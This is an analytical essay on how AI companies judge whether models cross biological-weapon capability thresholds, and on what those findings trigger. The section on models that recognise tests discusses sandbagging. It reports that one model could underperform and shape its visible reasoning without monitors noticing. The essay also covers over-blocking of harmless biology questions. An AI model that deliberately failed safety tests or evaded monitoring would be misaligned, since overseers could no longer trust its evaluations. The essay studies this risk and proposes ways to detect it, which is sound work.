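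Later announcements from OpenAI are harder to interpret. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the test results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for approved life scientists, "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below the threshold for Critical. That sounds firmer than September's "precautionarily treated", but the two models passed and failed the same tests for High when judged by the warning scores in the September document. The difference seems to be in the phrasing, and the June wording is not proof that a novice could make a weapon with GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

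A precautionary classification also tends to carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic admits that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1. It treats the model as over that threshold largely because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models it had treated the same way. This is sensible, but it means that a classification made because of doubt about one model becomes the reason for classifying its successors, and nobody has to resolve the doubt. Anthropic also says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant protections are in place. This doesn't make the company's users less safe, but a health ministry deciding how much to spend on defences would want to know whether novices can now make weapons, and a precautionary classification doesn't establish that.

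Precaution can also block harmless work. To stop this, Anthropic adjusted Claude Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 so that they blocked biology questions about 85% less often, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If the adjustment was right, most of the earlier blocks had prevented no harm. The company kept its restrictions on fields with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

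### Doubt at the upper threshold

Anthropic had put Opus 4 over its lower threshold because of uncertainty, but in 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the upper threshold, CB-2, despite similar doubt. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic was already doing most of what a finding of CB-2 would have required. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company, if a model reaches CB-2, to protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, applied to a wider range of uses. Anthropic had already widened its restrictions for Mythos 5 to cover more dual-use biology research, and it kept those restrictions for Mythos 5.1. The remaining requirements were to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers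 on how to detect and respond to them.

In September, Anthropic gave four reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The model had few new ideas, its strategic judgement was poor, its confidence in technical claims was poorly calibrated, and it made mistakes that took expertise to catch. It tended to present optimistic plans and dismiss practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others carried them into their later work. A world-leading specialist would be valuable because the team wouldn't need to check the specialist's work in this way.

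In one exercise that pointed in the other direction, Anthropic and a firm called Frontier Design Group asked five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is close to what CB-2 concerns, which is whether a model can stand in for expertise that a team lacks.

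It is still weak evidence. With only two specialist teams, a poor performance by one could have decided the comparison. The teams wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and an ordinary specialist in plant disease is far below the level of the few hundred people in the world to whom CB-2 refers. But if Anthropic's general conclusion is right, the exercise suggests that models are getting closer to the best experts. They may already be able to replace a competent specialist in writing plans, but not one of the very best.

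When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it again found its model to be below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of two further exercises, on viruses that infect bacteria and on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

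Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. Without one, each model's modest improvement on the last can seem too small to matter. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden change in advance. This is a good criticism. Anthropic could say, for example, what feasibility score from how many teams would make it reconsider, and saying so would not help an attacker.

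Another proposal, from *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. This would give a name to the position Mythos 5 was in. It would also create more boundaries to argue over, but a wrong call at a warning level matters less than one at CB-2, so the company would have less reason to resist a warning level.

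### Low scores from models that recognise tests

Anthropic and OpenAI rest their findings at the upper threshold on what their models failed to do, so it matters whether a model might fail on purpose. Suppose that in the opening example a model over the threshold hides its ability often enough to fail 30% of the time instead of 2%. After a fail, the chance that the model is over the threshold is now

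(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 11%

That is more than 13 times the earlier figure. The test hasn't changed, but a fail no longer comes close to ruling anything out.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this by pushing the model to evade monitoring, so it is evidence of what Astra can do, not of what it does unprompted. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra followed instructions about the content of that reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors successfully.

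Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. The helpful-only version refused or did worse than expected on a small share of sensitive biology tasks, but Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference to its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as one limitation of its case on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals of its own), that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The same possibility weakens the company's case on biology, because that case also relies on the model's failures.

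There is no sign that any of these models was hiding dangerous biological skills, but companies will need more evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. They can get some of it by retraining a model on the task for a while and checking whether its score jumps, since a hidden skill should come back faster than a new one can develop. Ordinary scientific use would also expose a model that designs excellent proteins for paying customers but poor ones in a safety test.

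### What a finding triggers

A finding affects how people can use the model, how well the company protects its weights, and in one case whether development can continue.

| Finding | Protection against misuse | Protection of weights | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Required before release | Required during development | Continues |
| OpenAI Critical | Required during development | Required during development | Halts until OpenAI specifies adequate protections |
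| Anthropic CB-1 | Automatic classifiers, search for ways around them, exemptions for trusted users | Security controls against theft | No halt required |
| Anthropic CB-2 | At least as strong, and covering more uses | At least as strong | No halt required |

Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry at CB-2 than it promises to do alone. It thinks developers would probably need about the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop most operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

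Safeguards strict enough for the general public would get in the way of many biologists, so both companies offer vetted scientists a separate option. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI checks that an applicant is a real organisation with a legitimate research purpose, proper oversight and good security, and it can withdraw access later. The model still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

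Under these arrangements, the decision depends partly on who is asking. That suits biology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker might type the same question. It also favours scientists at established institutions over good scientists at small or poor ones, who may find it harder to show the required governance and security.

Safeguards only work if the company applies them. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are less worrying than the general public, but the protection was missing even though Anthropic had classified its models correctly throughout.

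### What the Critical finding in cybersecurity shows about biology

No company has announced a biological finding at its upper threshold, so the nearest precedent is OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity. Before releasing the model on 3 September 2026, OpenAI encrypted the model's weights, tightened access to them and began monitoring all the model's use of software tools inside the company, with staff on call to stop it. For the public release, it strengthened the safeguards against cyberattacks and added monitoring for harmful actions the model might take on its own.

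The episode shows that OpenAI is willing to give a model its highest rating and can then meet the "halt until" condition within weeks. A biological finding under the 2025 framework would therefore not necessarily end a project, and might instead lead to a short pause and a release under tighter control.

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity doesn't show whether it is close to Critical in biology, because OpenAI rates the two areas separately, with different tests. The evidence was also different in kind, because the cybersecurity test was nearly the same as the dangerous act. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and it did both without their advice. A high score on such a test comes close to proving that a model has reached the threshold. The rating was still open to argument, because OpenAI went ahead with it even though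 Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

Testers can't safely do the same in biology, so a Critical finding there would have to rest on proxy tasks and expert opinion, which leaves more room for disagreement and delay. Remedies also take longer in biology. OpenAI reported the software flaws that Astra had found to the programs' maintainers, who can fix them in days or weeks, but nobody can protect a population against a new disease that quickly. Safeguards good enough to release a model rated Critical for cyberattacks might therefore be far too weak for one rated Critical in biology.

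OpenAI applied precautionary classification at the upper threshold when it restricted Astra before confirming the Critical finding, and that part of the episode would be worth copying. The framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to do the same for biology, where a precautionary finding would be much harder to confirm or withdraw.

### Companies as judges of their own models

A company that classifies its own model has a financial interest in the result and can also change the threshold. The most awkward example is Anthropic's revision of CB-2 in May 2026, which replaced "significantly help" with the ability to substitute for a scarce specialist. Anthropic thought Mythos 5, released after the change, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced actors. That wording is very close to the old threshold's, although the old threshold also required a more destructive weapon.

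No public evidence suggests that Anthropic changed the definition to suit Mythos 5. But outsiders can't check, and even an honest revision looks suspicious when the next model benefits from it. A company could avoid this suspicion by applying both the old and new definitions to the first model it tests after a change and publishing both results.

There is a serious case for letting experts within the company make these decisions. Fixed rules would need more dependable scores than the tests now provide. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the Virology Capabilities Test. Before the update, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Afterward, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Only Opus 5 would have exceeded a threshold of 0.57 before the update, and only Mythos 5 would have exceeded it afterward. Companies also disagree on where to set the threshold. Anthropic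 treats a score on this test as notable when it reaches the expert average, while OpenAI uses a higher mark. An experienced biologist who has spent two days with a model can see that neither gap between the two models' scores means much.

But a discretionary decision is only as reliable as the experts who make it. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but objected that the finding may have depended on fewer than ten people, with only three rating the model's help with chemical weapons. They were more troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks before release, although it had given outside groups a near-final version to study other risks. They suggested letting an outside assessor see all the unpublished evidence, ask questions and publish a conclusion, which would keep expert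 judgement but no longer leave it to the company alone.

Such reviews can produce real disagreement. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns a different danger, but METR saw unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. A company that publishes such a verdict about itself deserves some credit, but it can also decline to request a review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so, and he thought it should at least request one next time.

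Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It won't commit to the strictest standards alone, because if a careful company paused, careless ones could set the pace of development. That argument has some force against halting development unilaterally, but much less against outside review, which takes a company little time and gives its competitors no advantage.

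Government testers are the obvious candidates for that role. They don't sell models, and some have access to secrets that a company's staff can't see. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for instance, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting. But companies decide how to use the results, and the testers work to the companies' timetables. The AISI tests that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra covered whether people could monitor the model's reasoning, not biology. AISI had limited time and could not finish its work on longer tasks.
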